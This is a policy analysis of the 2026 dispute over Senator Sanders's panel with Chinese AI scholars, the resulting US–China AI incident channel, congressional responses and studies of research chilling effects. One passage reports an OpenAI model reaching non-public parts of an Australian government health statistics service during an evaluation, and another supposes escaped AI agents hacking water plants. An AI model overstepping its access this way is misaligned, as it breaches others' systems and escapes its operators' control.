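Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, was harsher than other critics, calling Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security" in a Fox Business interview. Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel* connects his comments to the panel. In the remarks quoted by Crooks and Liars (2026), a partisan blog hostile to Crawford, he cited as evidence that Sanders had visited the Soviet Union during the Cold War and "embraces Chinese communism", but did not identify anything that Xue or Zeng might learn or do.

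Fox News (2026) accused Sanders of "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials" and quoted Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican. Harrigan objected that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus, while Sanders was offering China "a seat at the table" on American policy. After the event, the Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy". The board also wrote that Xue and Zeng had argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails, which overstates what they said. Xue listed UN bodies among existing efforts he considered ineffective, and Zeng mentioned that he had once briefed the Security Council.

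These attacks combine three separate objections: that the guests hold state-backed posts, that Beijing gains if American AI slows down, and that foreigners should not shape American rules.

### The guests' posts

The claim about state ties is true. Xue is a counsellor to China's State Council and chairs a science ministry-backed national expert committee on AI governance. Zeng sits on the same committee. Sanders mentioned both men's committee roles when he introduced them but left out Xue's State Council post.

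Three weeks later, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) made the fullest case against the guests. The institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin and American leadership in computing, called them "veteran PRC state-media voices". It cited Zeng's 2022 article in China Daily, in which he opposed "exclusive groups" in AI governance and used one of Xi Jinping's slogans. It also cited an interview in which Xue told CGTN, the state broadcaster, that American chip restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to innovate.

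This is good evidence that both men publicly support Beijing's positions, and a viewer should not expect either to criticise his government on a livestream. But the institute also claimed that Xue repeated his argument against export controls "on a US Senate platform", and the transcript contains no such remark. The institute also says the CGTN interview took place less than three months before the panel, although it dates the interview to February 2025, which was 14 months before.

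Stoll and Harrigan relied more on Tsinghua's reputation. Stoll cited the university's work with the military and its alleged links to cyber-espionage, including the targeting of Alaskan networks in 2018. These concerns have little bearing on a public video call with a scholar who has spent his career on science policy, though they are reasons to be careful about a joint laboratory at Tsinghua.

Zeng's objection to superintelligence applies to Chinese developers as much as American ones, and China has ambitious projects, such as Zhu Songchun's BIGAI. The guests' main message therefore did not simply repeat the line of a government that wants to win the AI race. The men's positions could make them more useful, since the chair of a national expert committee has a better chance than an independent professor of getting a warning to Chinese officials.

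### Whether Beijing gains from a slower America

Sanders's data centre bill would bind only America, and his own office said it was designed to "slow down the development of AI". This leaves it open to the objection that China would gain if it did not restrain its own companies. Two Senate Democrats opposed the bill on these grounds. Mark Warner of Virginia called it "idiocy", and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called it "China First".

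Neither Chinese guest endorsed the bill or mentioned data centres. "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI," Zeng told the panel. Both men wanted scientists in the two countries to work together on safety, which would not by itself slow anyone's AI development. A ban on superintelligence would slow development, but the proposed ban would apply to everyone.

In *Bernie the Dupe*, a column in a Wall Street Journal opinion newsletter, Butler rejects any collaboration with China on AI. He argues that the Soviet Union often broke its arms agreements and that only American force made it comply. Tegmark's answer, that shared danger can replace trust, works only if both governments are convinced that they could not control a superintelligence. A government that thought it could control one might sign a treaty and keep developing one in secret. None of the four speakers explained how inspectors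 would detect this, which was the largest gap in their case.

There is separate evidence that people in China have tried to influence the American debate. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that accounts originating there had used its models to write social media posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Rosen (2026) acknowledges in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* that the company found no sign that the posts had spread much beyond the operation itself. Rosen still calls the panel a "baffling decision" and faults Sanders for taking lessons on ethics from one of the world's worst abusers of human rights.

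The Bitcoin Policy Institute went further and called the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign" in a report. Its evidence is that Chinese state media and some American groups with foreign donors criticise American data centres, and that Sanders opposes data centres and invited two Chinese scholars. The report does not show that anyone in Beijing, or any of those donors, proposed or paid for the panel. Samm Sacks, a scholar of US–China technology policy, thought Chinese media were probably exploiting complaints that Americans already had, according to Domino Theory. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, used to be Bessent's adviser and chief speechwriter, so it is not independent support for Bessent's criticism.

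### Foreign advice on American rules

Xue and Zeng mostly described how China regulates AI, because Sanders asked about it. Bessent's complaint about foreign nationals assumes that they told Americans how to regulate it. The proposals for new American rules came from Tegmark, who works in Massachusetts. The event was a public discussion, not a committee hearing on a bill, and Congress was free to ignore all four speakers.

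Bessent does disagree with Xue about safety standards. Xue wants American, Chinese and other scientists to write them together, while Bessent wants the United States to set them for the world. If Washington adopted jointly written standards, a Chinese specialist would have had some influence on rules that American companies follow. Whether that is harmful depends on the standard. A shared procedure for reporting dangerous failures would do the United States little harm, while a list of permitted political opinions would be unacceptable, though nobody on the panel suggested one.

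Sanders answered Bessent and Andreessen a few hours before the event. He told reporters that if "President Trump can sit down with President Xi," leading scientists from the two countries could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He added that competition with China did not rule out cooperation to keep AI safe. His reply rebuts the idea that talking to Chinese people about AI is wrong in itself, but it doesn't address the worry about one-sided restraint, which concerns what Americans might agree to.

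### Bessent's own talks with China

On 14 May, 15 days after the panel, Bessent, in Beijing for Trump's summit with Xi, announced that the two governments were discussing guardrails for AI. According to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. Sanders had told his panel that he was "surprised and delighted" by press reports that AI safety would be on the summit agenda.

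The guests' state posts do not distinguish the panel from Bessent's talks, because his counterparts in Beijing were the Chinese government itself. One difference is that officials negotiate for the president and can draw on secret intelligence, while a senator who opposes the president's AI policy cannot commit the country to anything and might mislead Beijing about what Washington would accept. That is an argument for leaving negotiations to the government, but the panel did not negotiate anything.

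Bessent wanted to control who gets hold of powerful models while keeping America's lead, which he thought was why Beijing was willing to talk. Sanders wanted limits on the models themselves. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, issued on 11 May, he urged Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and draw up "AI redlines" for dangerous behaviour, and to move towards a treaty banning superintelligence. Sharing technical information would go well beyond anything his panel had done.

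Bessent insisted that Washington would rely on "US best practices, US values" and then "roll those out to the world", according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. This fits his view that America should set the standard. But a protocol with China needs China's agreement, so Chinese officials would have some say in its terms, probably much more than Xue and Zeng had at the Capitol.

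### Letters to the Justice Department and the FBI

The panel's clearest political consequence was a 10 June letter from Senator Tom Cotton to the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche. Cotton (2026) asked for a "full investigation" of foreign efforts to influence American policy on data centres. He cited the panel, described two of its four speakers as "Chinese government affiliates" and called Tsinghua a "crown jewel" of military-civil fusion. He complained that nobody in the alleged influence network had faced charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people to register if they do political work in the United States for foreign governments or other foreign interests.

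Cotton mentions the panel right after a claim that foreign-funded charities had put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, whose report he cites, attributes that money to donors including a Swiss and a British billionaire. Cotton does not allege that any of it paid for the panel, but a hurried reader could easily think so.

Two other letters relied on the same report. In one, three Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, including its chairman, Brett Guthrie, asked FBI Director Kash Patel and two White House advisers for a briefing by 18 June, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026). In the other, six House members asked the Justice Department on 21 July to look into whether groups involved in AI policy had broken disclosure laws. That letter, from the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026),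 does not mention the panel.

No inquiry into Tegmark, Krueger, Xue or Zeng appears to have become public, nor has any subpoena or challenge to their funding. But an investigation of the kind Cotton wanted could begin without an announcement. A scientist considering a similar invitation would also know that a senator had cited this one in a letter to the Justice Department and copied the director of the CIA.

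Sanders planned another event on AI risk, a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, with Tegmark, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). None of the three named speakers worked in China. Sanders may have wanted to avoid another dispute, or may have thought Republican senators would be more likely to come.

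## Congress and the official US–China talks on AI

Before Senator Sanders's panel, the American and Chinese governments had held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on President Biden's National Security Council, and Seth Center, a State Department envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. China's foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania.

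Accounts differ on why the meeting led nowhere. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade because the Americans brought technical experts while China brought political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that both sides lacked technical expertise because diplomats and security generalists ran the talks. The jobs of the two officials who led the American delegation fit the second account better, though technical experts may have travelled with them.

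The Geneva channel did not outlast the Biden administration. Later in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his restraint depend on the other's, so the affirmation required little negotiation.

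### From Beijing to Shenzhen

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. Five weeks later, at the Beijing summit, Bessent announced plans for the protocol on powerful models. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Beijing presented this as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement by June.

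The first session was held in New York in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under that trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A Chinese-language report on the same briefing, 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, names the two leads as Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is also China's chief trade negotiator with the United States. Neither report mentions any AI specialists.

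Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and both governments published the results on 26 September. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a Super Intelligence Dialogue on "risks and benefits", due to meet next by November. China's one-page statement also included an incident mechanism and an AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

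The governments have not published what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what the side receiving a warning should do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists these gaps and illustrates them with a real case. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, U.S. officials would have to decide whether to warn China, whose officials would have to judge whether it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

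Bessent raised expectations for the November round in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said that the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of a Straits Times article.

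There is no public evidence that a separate round of talks took place. As of 17 November, the governments had announced no date for one. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent described the results on CNBC the next day and spoke of an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no dialogue session or delegation.

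The silence is notable because China publicised a smaller trade meeting. Its commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the November exchange. There is also no public sign that CAISI, the Chinese safety network CnAISDA or any of its members took part in the September or November talks.

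The agreement on military AI is also uncertain. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but then spoke only of "major military actions". Only the first phrase would clearly cover a single drone choosing a target. Xinhua does not mention a military agreement. At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

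### What members of Congress asked for

Members of Congress wrote several letters to the administration before and during the September summit. On 18 September, Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chair, urged Trump not to make concessions and to redouble efforts to keep American AI and allied chipmaking technology from China, according to The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026). He also raised Taiwan, Americans detained in China and reports that Chinese entities had helped Iran target American troops. The article reports no objection to talks on AI. His demand to keep American AI from China could still limit them, because a method for testing dangerous capabilities might count as American AI technology.

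On the same day, 29 House Democrats, led by senior Foreign Affairs Committee members Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, asked Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio for a sustained dialogue with China. They wrote that the two countries had "no reliable means to inform one another of or jointly address risks", according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). One of their four requests was for the government to help American and Chinese AI researchers discuss safety. Sanders had faced fierce criticism for hosting such a discussion five months earlier.

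On 23 September Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement. They wanted it to cover standards for developing and testing models, monitoring, human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

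The next day's letter came from members of both parties. Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, chair the Problem Solvers Caucus, a House group that looks for bipartisan compromises. Together with the caucus's working group on AI, they called for stronger US–China coordination on safety, "including testing and incident reporting" (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026). They also wanted clear consequences for AI-enabled cyber activity against American infrastructure.

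| Request | Who made it | Publicly known result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for emergencies or incident reports | House Democrats; Problem Solvers | Agreed in September, with no published threshold |
| Coordination or common standards on testing | Senators; Problem Solvers | Bessent expected an exchange of methods; no exchange announced |
| Safety talks between researchers | House Democrats | None announced |
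| Human control of autonomous systems | Senators | An understanding on military decisions, according to Bessent |
| Verification of any agreement | Senators | None announced |
| Tighter limits on AI and chip technology | Moolenaar | New Commerce Department limits on chips in November |

The letters probably did not produce the incident channel. Bessent had been discussing AI safeguards with China since May, and Berkowitz reports that he focused on the channel in talks the weekend before the summit. It is also unclear whether Moolenaar influenced the new chip limits, which followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy. The letters are better evidence of the political support Bessent could draw on if he wanted to go further.

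The senators and the Problem Solvers want different kinds of cooperation, although both mention testing. A formal agreement with verification requires each side to prove it has kept its promises, and inspectors might need access to models or data centres. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against starting with such an agreement. They prefer regular exchanges in which each government shares its methods for assessing and reducing risks, then decides for itself what to adopt. An American tester could then explain a safer way to evaluate a model's hacking abilities without waiting for China to accept a limit on its own models. But neither government would be obliged to act on what it learned.

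In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious for the next phase of talks. Two months later, the US and Chinese governments agreed to a crisis channel but published no red lines.

### Objections to the talks themselves

Few Republicans in Congress seem to have opposed the official AI talks themselves. In May, James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor that the two countries needed dialogue to reach "some kind of international agreement". The most sceptical senator in that article was a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who doubted that China was trustworthy and thought a channel would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details.

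This contrasts with the Republican attacks on Sanders's panel. One explanation is party loyalty, since Republicans had reason to give Trump's Treasury secretary more latitude than a left-wing senator. Another is that only Sanders wanted to limit what companies could build. The official talks had also produced few details to attack.

Blumenthal's objection would be stronger if the talks became technical. Two cabinet-level officials are unlikely to give away a trade secret in a general discussion of risk, but engineers who compare tests might reveal how an American company protects its models. Former American officials countered in July that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Both arguments could be right, because if Washington learns something about Chinese systems from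 an exchange, Beijing will probably learn something in return. The benefit would depend on choosing subjects where each government gains from the other's precautions.

### What Congress can do to the channel

Congress did not vote on the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Trump did not need its approval to start it. If the formal agreement the senators want were a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to consent. Congress can influence a less formal channel in other ways.

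One way Congress could limit the talks is through funding. It could forbid the Treasury to spend anything on them, or require advance certification of each meeting, on the model of the Wolf Amendment. The Justice Department objected that the amendment interfered in the president's diplomacy, and a president would probably raise the same objection here. It seems strong for a meeting between Bessent and a Chinese vice premier, but weaker for Commerce Department engineers who want to share a set of test questions. Congress could therefore block technical contact more easily than top-level diplomacy, although several of the September letters asked for more technical contact.

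Congress could also help by funding more testers at CAISI and directing some of them to prepare exchanges with China. If the current stopgap budget lasts into the spring, the new Congress will set the conditions in the budget that replaces it.

Reporting requirements are a milder tool. The Case-Zablocki Act requires the State Department to send Congress the texts of international agreements and, since 2023, of important non-binding documents. The chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee can request a non-binding document in writing. If the incident channel has written terms, Meeks could request them this way, though documents that the armed forces or intelligence agencies conclude under their own authority are exempt. A regular confidential report on subjects and participants would reveal less to outsiders than a public hearing and would not delay an urgent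 warning the way the Wolf Amendment's 30-day notice requirement would.

In hearings, members could reasonably ask Bessent who answers the emergency channel at night and what event would make him use it. Officials might have to answer some of these questions in closed session, since an attacker who knew the exact threshold for an alert could keep the damage just below it.

Congress can also pass laws that limit what the negotiators can offer. During the September summit, Senate Democrats pressed for votes on two bipartisan chip bills, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Tom Cotton's bill would require location tracking on advanced chips and make exporters report diversions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a similar version 42–0 in March. The second bill, from the Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts, would press allies to restrict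 sales of chipmaking equipment to China. If an ally refused, American controls would apply to its companies' equipment.

Republicans had agreed to put both bills in a package of amendments to the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which was stalled until after the elections. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued that Congress should set AI export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks with China. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of having "negotiated away" the controls. The White House replied that it had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

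Kim, who had been open to AI talks in May, sponsors the Ricketts bill and joined Schumer and Warren at their press conference. These positions are compatible. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter controls, also supports talks limited to safety, and MacCarthy and Schonander want chips kept out of the talks. A law could help keep them out, because Bessent could not trade away a restriction that only Congress could lift.

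Beijing may not accept the separation. The Chinese government complained that such bills would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order", and it conducts its AI dialogue with Washington as part of the trade talks. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport for their summit that week and called for more communication on AI safety. The new controls evidently did not prevent the summit. They may have made a working-level AI session less likely, but no public evidence connects the two.

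### Does the Treasury help or hinder technical contact?

Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of the trade negotiations that Trump had put him in charge of. He is close to the president and already knows his Chinese counterpart. If he wanted CAISI's testers at a meeting, he could ask Trump to send them. CAISI, a small unit inside the Commerce Department, could hardly arrange that itself. Bessent's role also gives the testers some political protection, because Republicans who attacked a scientist for talking to Beijing would be attacking an initiative of Trump's cabinet.

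The Treasury has not traditionally been an important agency for AI and has few people who could do the technical work. Asia Society expects the many agencies that will want to join the talks to stretch Bessent's small staff. It calls CAISI the government's largest source of expertise in testing frontier models and considers it essential to any serious discussion with China on the subject. But it also finds CAISI "politically awkward" as a formal counterpart because CAISI publishes critical assessments of Chinese models. A Chinese delegation might suspect that its answers in a safety meeting would be used in CAISI's next report on DeepSeek.

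Bessent would also have to borrow the testers from Lutnick's department. The two men had differed over chip restrictions, though Bessent played this down after Shenzhen, saying everyone was following the president's instructions. The planned move of three senior CAISI officials to the White House might bring them closer to the talks, but could also subject them to the Wolf Amendment.

Other agencies have relevant experience. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society suggests that these risks might be an easier first subject for the talks than cybersecurity, because neither government wants the knowledge to spread. Cybersecurity is harder because Washington accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure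 and because both governments use the same skills for attack and defence. But the American testers work with classified information, so even on nuclear risks they would probably have to discuss general methods instead of actual questions and results.

China has the same problem in a different form. CnAISDA has technical experts but no power to regulate, while the ministries and security agencies that have power lack a recognised centre for testing frontier models. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by exchanging non-sensitive technical information. That would require specialists on both sides, and He Lifeng, whose field is trade, would have to find China's in agencies outside his usual remit.

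Treasury leadership makes technical contact easier to start but harder to sustain. A minister's approval can bring engineers together for one meeting, but regular work requires an agency with staff who keep in touch between summits, and neither government has publicly assigned that job. Because the AI talks are linked to trade, officials might also cancel them if the tariff talks broke down, even if the engineers had no disagreements. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend pairing senior officials with technical experts from the main agencies, which would keep the Treasury's authority without relying on its knowledge of AI.

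### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November and take over in January 2027. Two days after the vote, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued that dialogue with China on AI would be necessary in the new Congress. He said the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do, and gave water authorities as an example (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

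Walkinshaw argues well for cooperation on accidents and on agents that nobody controls. If an escaped agent could shut down a water plant in either country, both governments would want to know how to stop it. His argument does not cover an attack ordered by one of the governments, a case the Problem Solvers address by demanding consequences. A useful incident channel would have to help officials distinguish such an attack from an accident or an escaped agent, which again requires people who can read a system's logs.

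The election could give more power to several lawmakers who wrote the September letters. When a party gains a majority, its senior member on a committee usually becomes chair. Meeks would then lead the House Foreign Affairs Committee and Cantwell the Senate Commerce Committee, which has written legislation on CAISI. Either could hold hearings on why the November round has no public record, or support funding for technical exchanges. Warren would be in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, where she could push for tighter chip controls. The new majority is therefore likely to press Trump to expand talks with China and restrict chip sales to it.

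Democrats do not appear to have announced whether they will renew the Select Committee when its mandate runs out. If they renew it under the present rules, the chair's subpoena power will pass from Moolenaar to a Democrat. Khanna, who favours both talks with China and closer testing of its models, is an obvious candidate for chair.

A Democratic chair might ask the Treasury for the terms of the incident channel, but would not necessarily end the investigations of companies and universities, since Democrats helped lead the DeepSeek investigation. If the House closes the committee instead, the standing committees could continue its inquiries. Congress would still need a two-thirds vote in both houses to pass a bill over Trump's veto.

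Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before the new Congress takes office. Ng reports that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, a week after the new members' terms begin. If the two governments let the truce expire, the Democrats may make their first decisions about the AI dialogue during a trade dispute.

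## How far scrutiny deters technical contact on AI safety

In September 2026, House Democrats asked the Trump administration to help American and Chinese researchers discuss AI safety. Such discussions would require researchers willing to take part, and critics of congressional scrutiny fear that many Americans would refuse.

### Why people might avoid lawful contact

The argument that scrutiny deters contact starts with uncertainty about the rules. A professor can check whether a Chinese institute is on the Entity List, but she cannot know whether a House committee will describe it as military-linked next year, or whether Congress will pass a bill that makes working with a current co-author a disqualifying tie.

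Publicity is another worry, because a member of Congress can draw attention to a scientist without accusing her of breaking any law. Senator Cotton came close to doing this in June, when he cited Sanders's panel with Chinese scientists in a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate.

The scientist bears the harm from such attention, while most of the benefits of safer AI go to other people. Suppose she thinks a joint paper with a Chinese colleague would be worth $10,000 to her career but has a 2% chance of costing her a $1 million grant. Her expected loss is $20,000, so she turns the paper down, even if its safety test would be worth millions to the public.

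Her university gains even less from a single paper and may have hundreds of millions of dollars in federal funding to protect. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to forbid work that the law allows. Berkeley and Georgia Tech, for example, left lawful joint institutes even though they disputed many of the Select Committee's findings about them.

The same reasoning can make people too willing to share. If the Chinese colleague passed the test to a weapons laboratory, the public would be harmed rather than the professor. Supporters of scrutiny can fairly reply that it is meant to deter some contact. Critics need to show that it also deters contact that would make both countries safer.

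Organisations can also exceed legal requirements by accident. In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference run by a foundation in San Diego, announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions. Its handbook linked to a government database that includes dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). NeurIPS withdrew the rule four days later. It admitted that the database covered a "significantly broader set of restrictions" than the law required it to follow, and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. There is no sign that anyone in Congress had asked for the rule, which suggests that it came from excessive caution about sanctions rather than fear of Congress.

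### The survey after the China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. It openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen, often for failing to disclose ties to China on grant applications. One of the accused was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. His laboratory closed after his arrest in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The department stopped using the initiative's name in 2022.

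Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, report an online survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They ran it between December 2021 and March 2022, as the initiative was ending, and found that:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers
- 65% worried about collaborating with China
- 42% were afraid to conduct research
- 61% had thought about leaving the United States
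- 45% of those who had received federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more

Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% worried that work with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. Engineers and computer scientists were more likely than others to want to avoid grants, and their greater fear of conducting research explained the difference.

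The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and the survey was for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that scientists founded in response to Chen's case. The researchers warn that frightened scientists may have been more likely to volunteer and that respondents may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. Both problems would exaggerate the harm. Two earlier surveys had similar results, which gives some reassurance. But 65% of the respondents in this survey said they felt unsafe because of anti-Asian hatred and violence, almost as many as the 67% who blamed government investigations.

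The House created the Select Committee ten months after the survey closed, so none of the answers can be about its work. Unlike a prosecutor, a committee chair cannot have a scientist arrested, so the figures probably overstate how scientists would react to a letter from Congress. The fear of making mistakes on forms is more relevant, because bills such as the SAFE Research Act would have required far more disclosure.

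Xie and colleagues also found that more scientists of Chinese origin were moving back to China. By 2018, the yearly number was already three to five times its 2005–2010 level, and the rise then sped up in most fields. They mention a widely shared Chinese article thanking Trump for sending home people like Zhu Songchun, the founder of BIGAI. The article is poor evidence of why Zhu returned, since he had joined Chinese talent programmes.

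### The NIH investigations

A better-designed study concerns the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research. In August 2018, its director asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021, known cases involved 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their grants or jobs.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares two groups of senior life scientists in the United States. The first group, of 35,140 people, had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The second, of 78,086, had published with colleagues in other foreign countries but not China. The paper measures how each group's output changed after 2018 and treats the difference between those changes as the effect of the investigations. This removes any influence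 that was the same for both groups.

The scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2% fewer medical papers than if they had followed the other group's trend. Citations to those papers fell by about 10%. The study cannot establish whether their work got worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite it.

Even if all 214 scientists in the known cases were in the first group, they would make up only 0.6% of it. Most of the effect must therefore have been on people who had not been investigated, which is consistent with a chilling effect. Jia and colleagues found no larger effect at universities with publicly reported cases than at others. That could mean that fear spread everywhere, or that something besides the investigations contributed.

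The pandemic is the most obvious other explanation for the decline, because it closed Chinese laboratories for long periods. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, but two of the three years studied after the investigations began were 2020 and 2021. The decline was larger in fields that work more with China, which would also be true if the pandemic had caused it. It was also larger in fields that depend more on NIH money, which the pandemic explains less easily.

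The researchers also interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost their NIH funding to suspensions, and one of them almost had to close a laboratory. Others said they could legally keep working with Chinese colleagues while holding NIH grants but feared that any reporting mistake would bring intense scrutiny. They also had to keep asking university administrators about changing rules. Several no longer started new projects with China. The interviews illustrate how scrutiny deters collaboration, including the part employers play, but 12 people are too few to show how common this is.

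Monica Bertagnolli, a later NIH director, acknowledged that government action against China had the unintended effect of "creating a difficult climate" for Asian American, Asian immigrant and Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the politics of health research.

NIH could suspend a scientist's funding, which the Select Committee cannot do. The study is therefore less relevant to the Committee's scrutiny than to what might happen if Congress passed the SIRA Act, or to the Pentagon's order that 30 universities audit their Chinese ties. The study also concerns medicine, where experiments often depend on a partner's patients and equipment, while an AI safety researcher can often download a Chinese model and study it without a partner.

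### AI papers by American and Chinese authors

Joint US–China AI research is no longer growing as it once did. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI papers published between 2000 and 2025. They call 2017 to 2021 a period of peak collaboration and 2022 to 2025 one of "strategic bifurcation", with separate clusters forming around the two countries. The Wire China reports that Marina Zhang, the lead author, dates the peak of US–China partnership in AI to 2019. In *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the think tank whose work the Select Committee used to classify Chinese universities, also puts the turning point for critical technologies in 2019. It adds that the United States is still China's largest research partner.

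The turn came four years before the Select Committee existed, so the committee cannot have caused it. It might have deepened the decline since 2023, but these studies do not test that. The most recent count shows no collapse. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, Knight found 141 papers on which American and Chinese laboratories collaborated, about 2.7% of the total. In 2024 there were 134 out of 4,497, or 3%. The number of joint papers rose slightly, but their share fell because the conference grew.

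Most figures given as shares have the same problem, because the foreign share falls when Chinese scientists publish many more papers with one another, even if nobody abandons a foreign colleague. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that between 2018 and 2022 the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields it could analyse, by 17.3 percentage points in psychology but only 2.7 in engineering. If security policy were the main cause, the share should have fallen more in engineering than in psychology. The study attributes much of the decline to the growth of China's own research.

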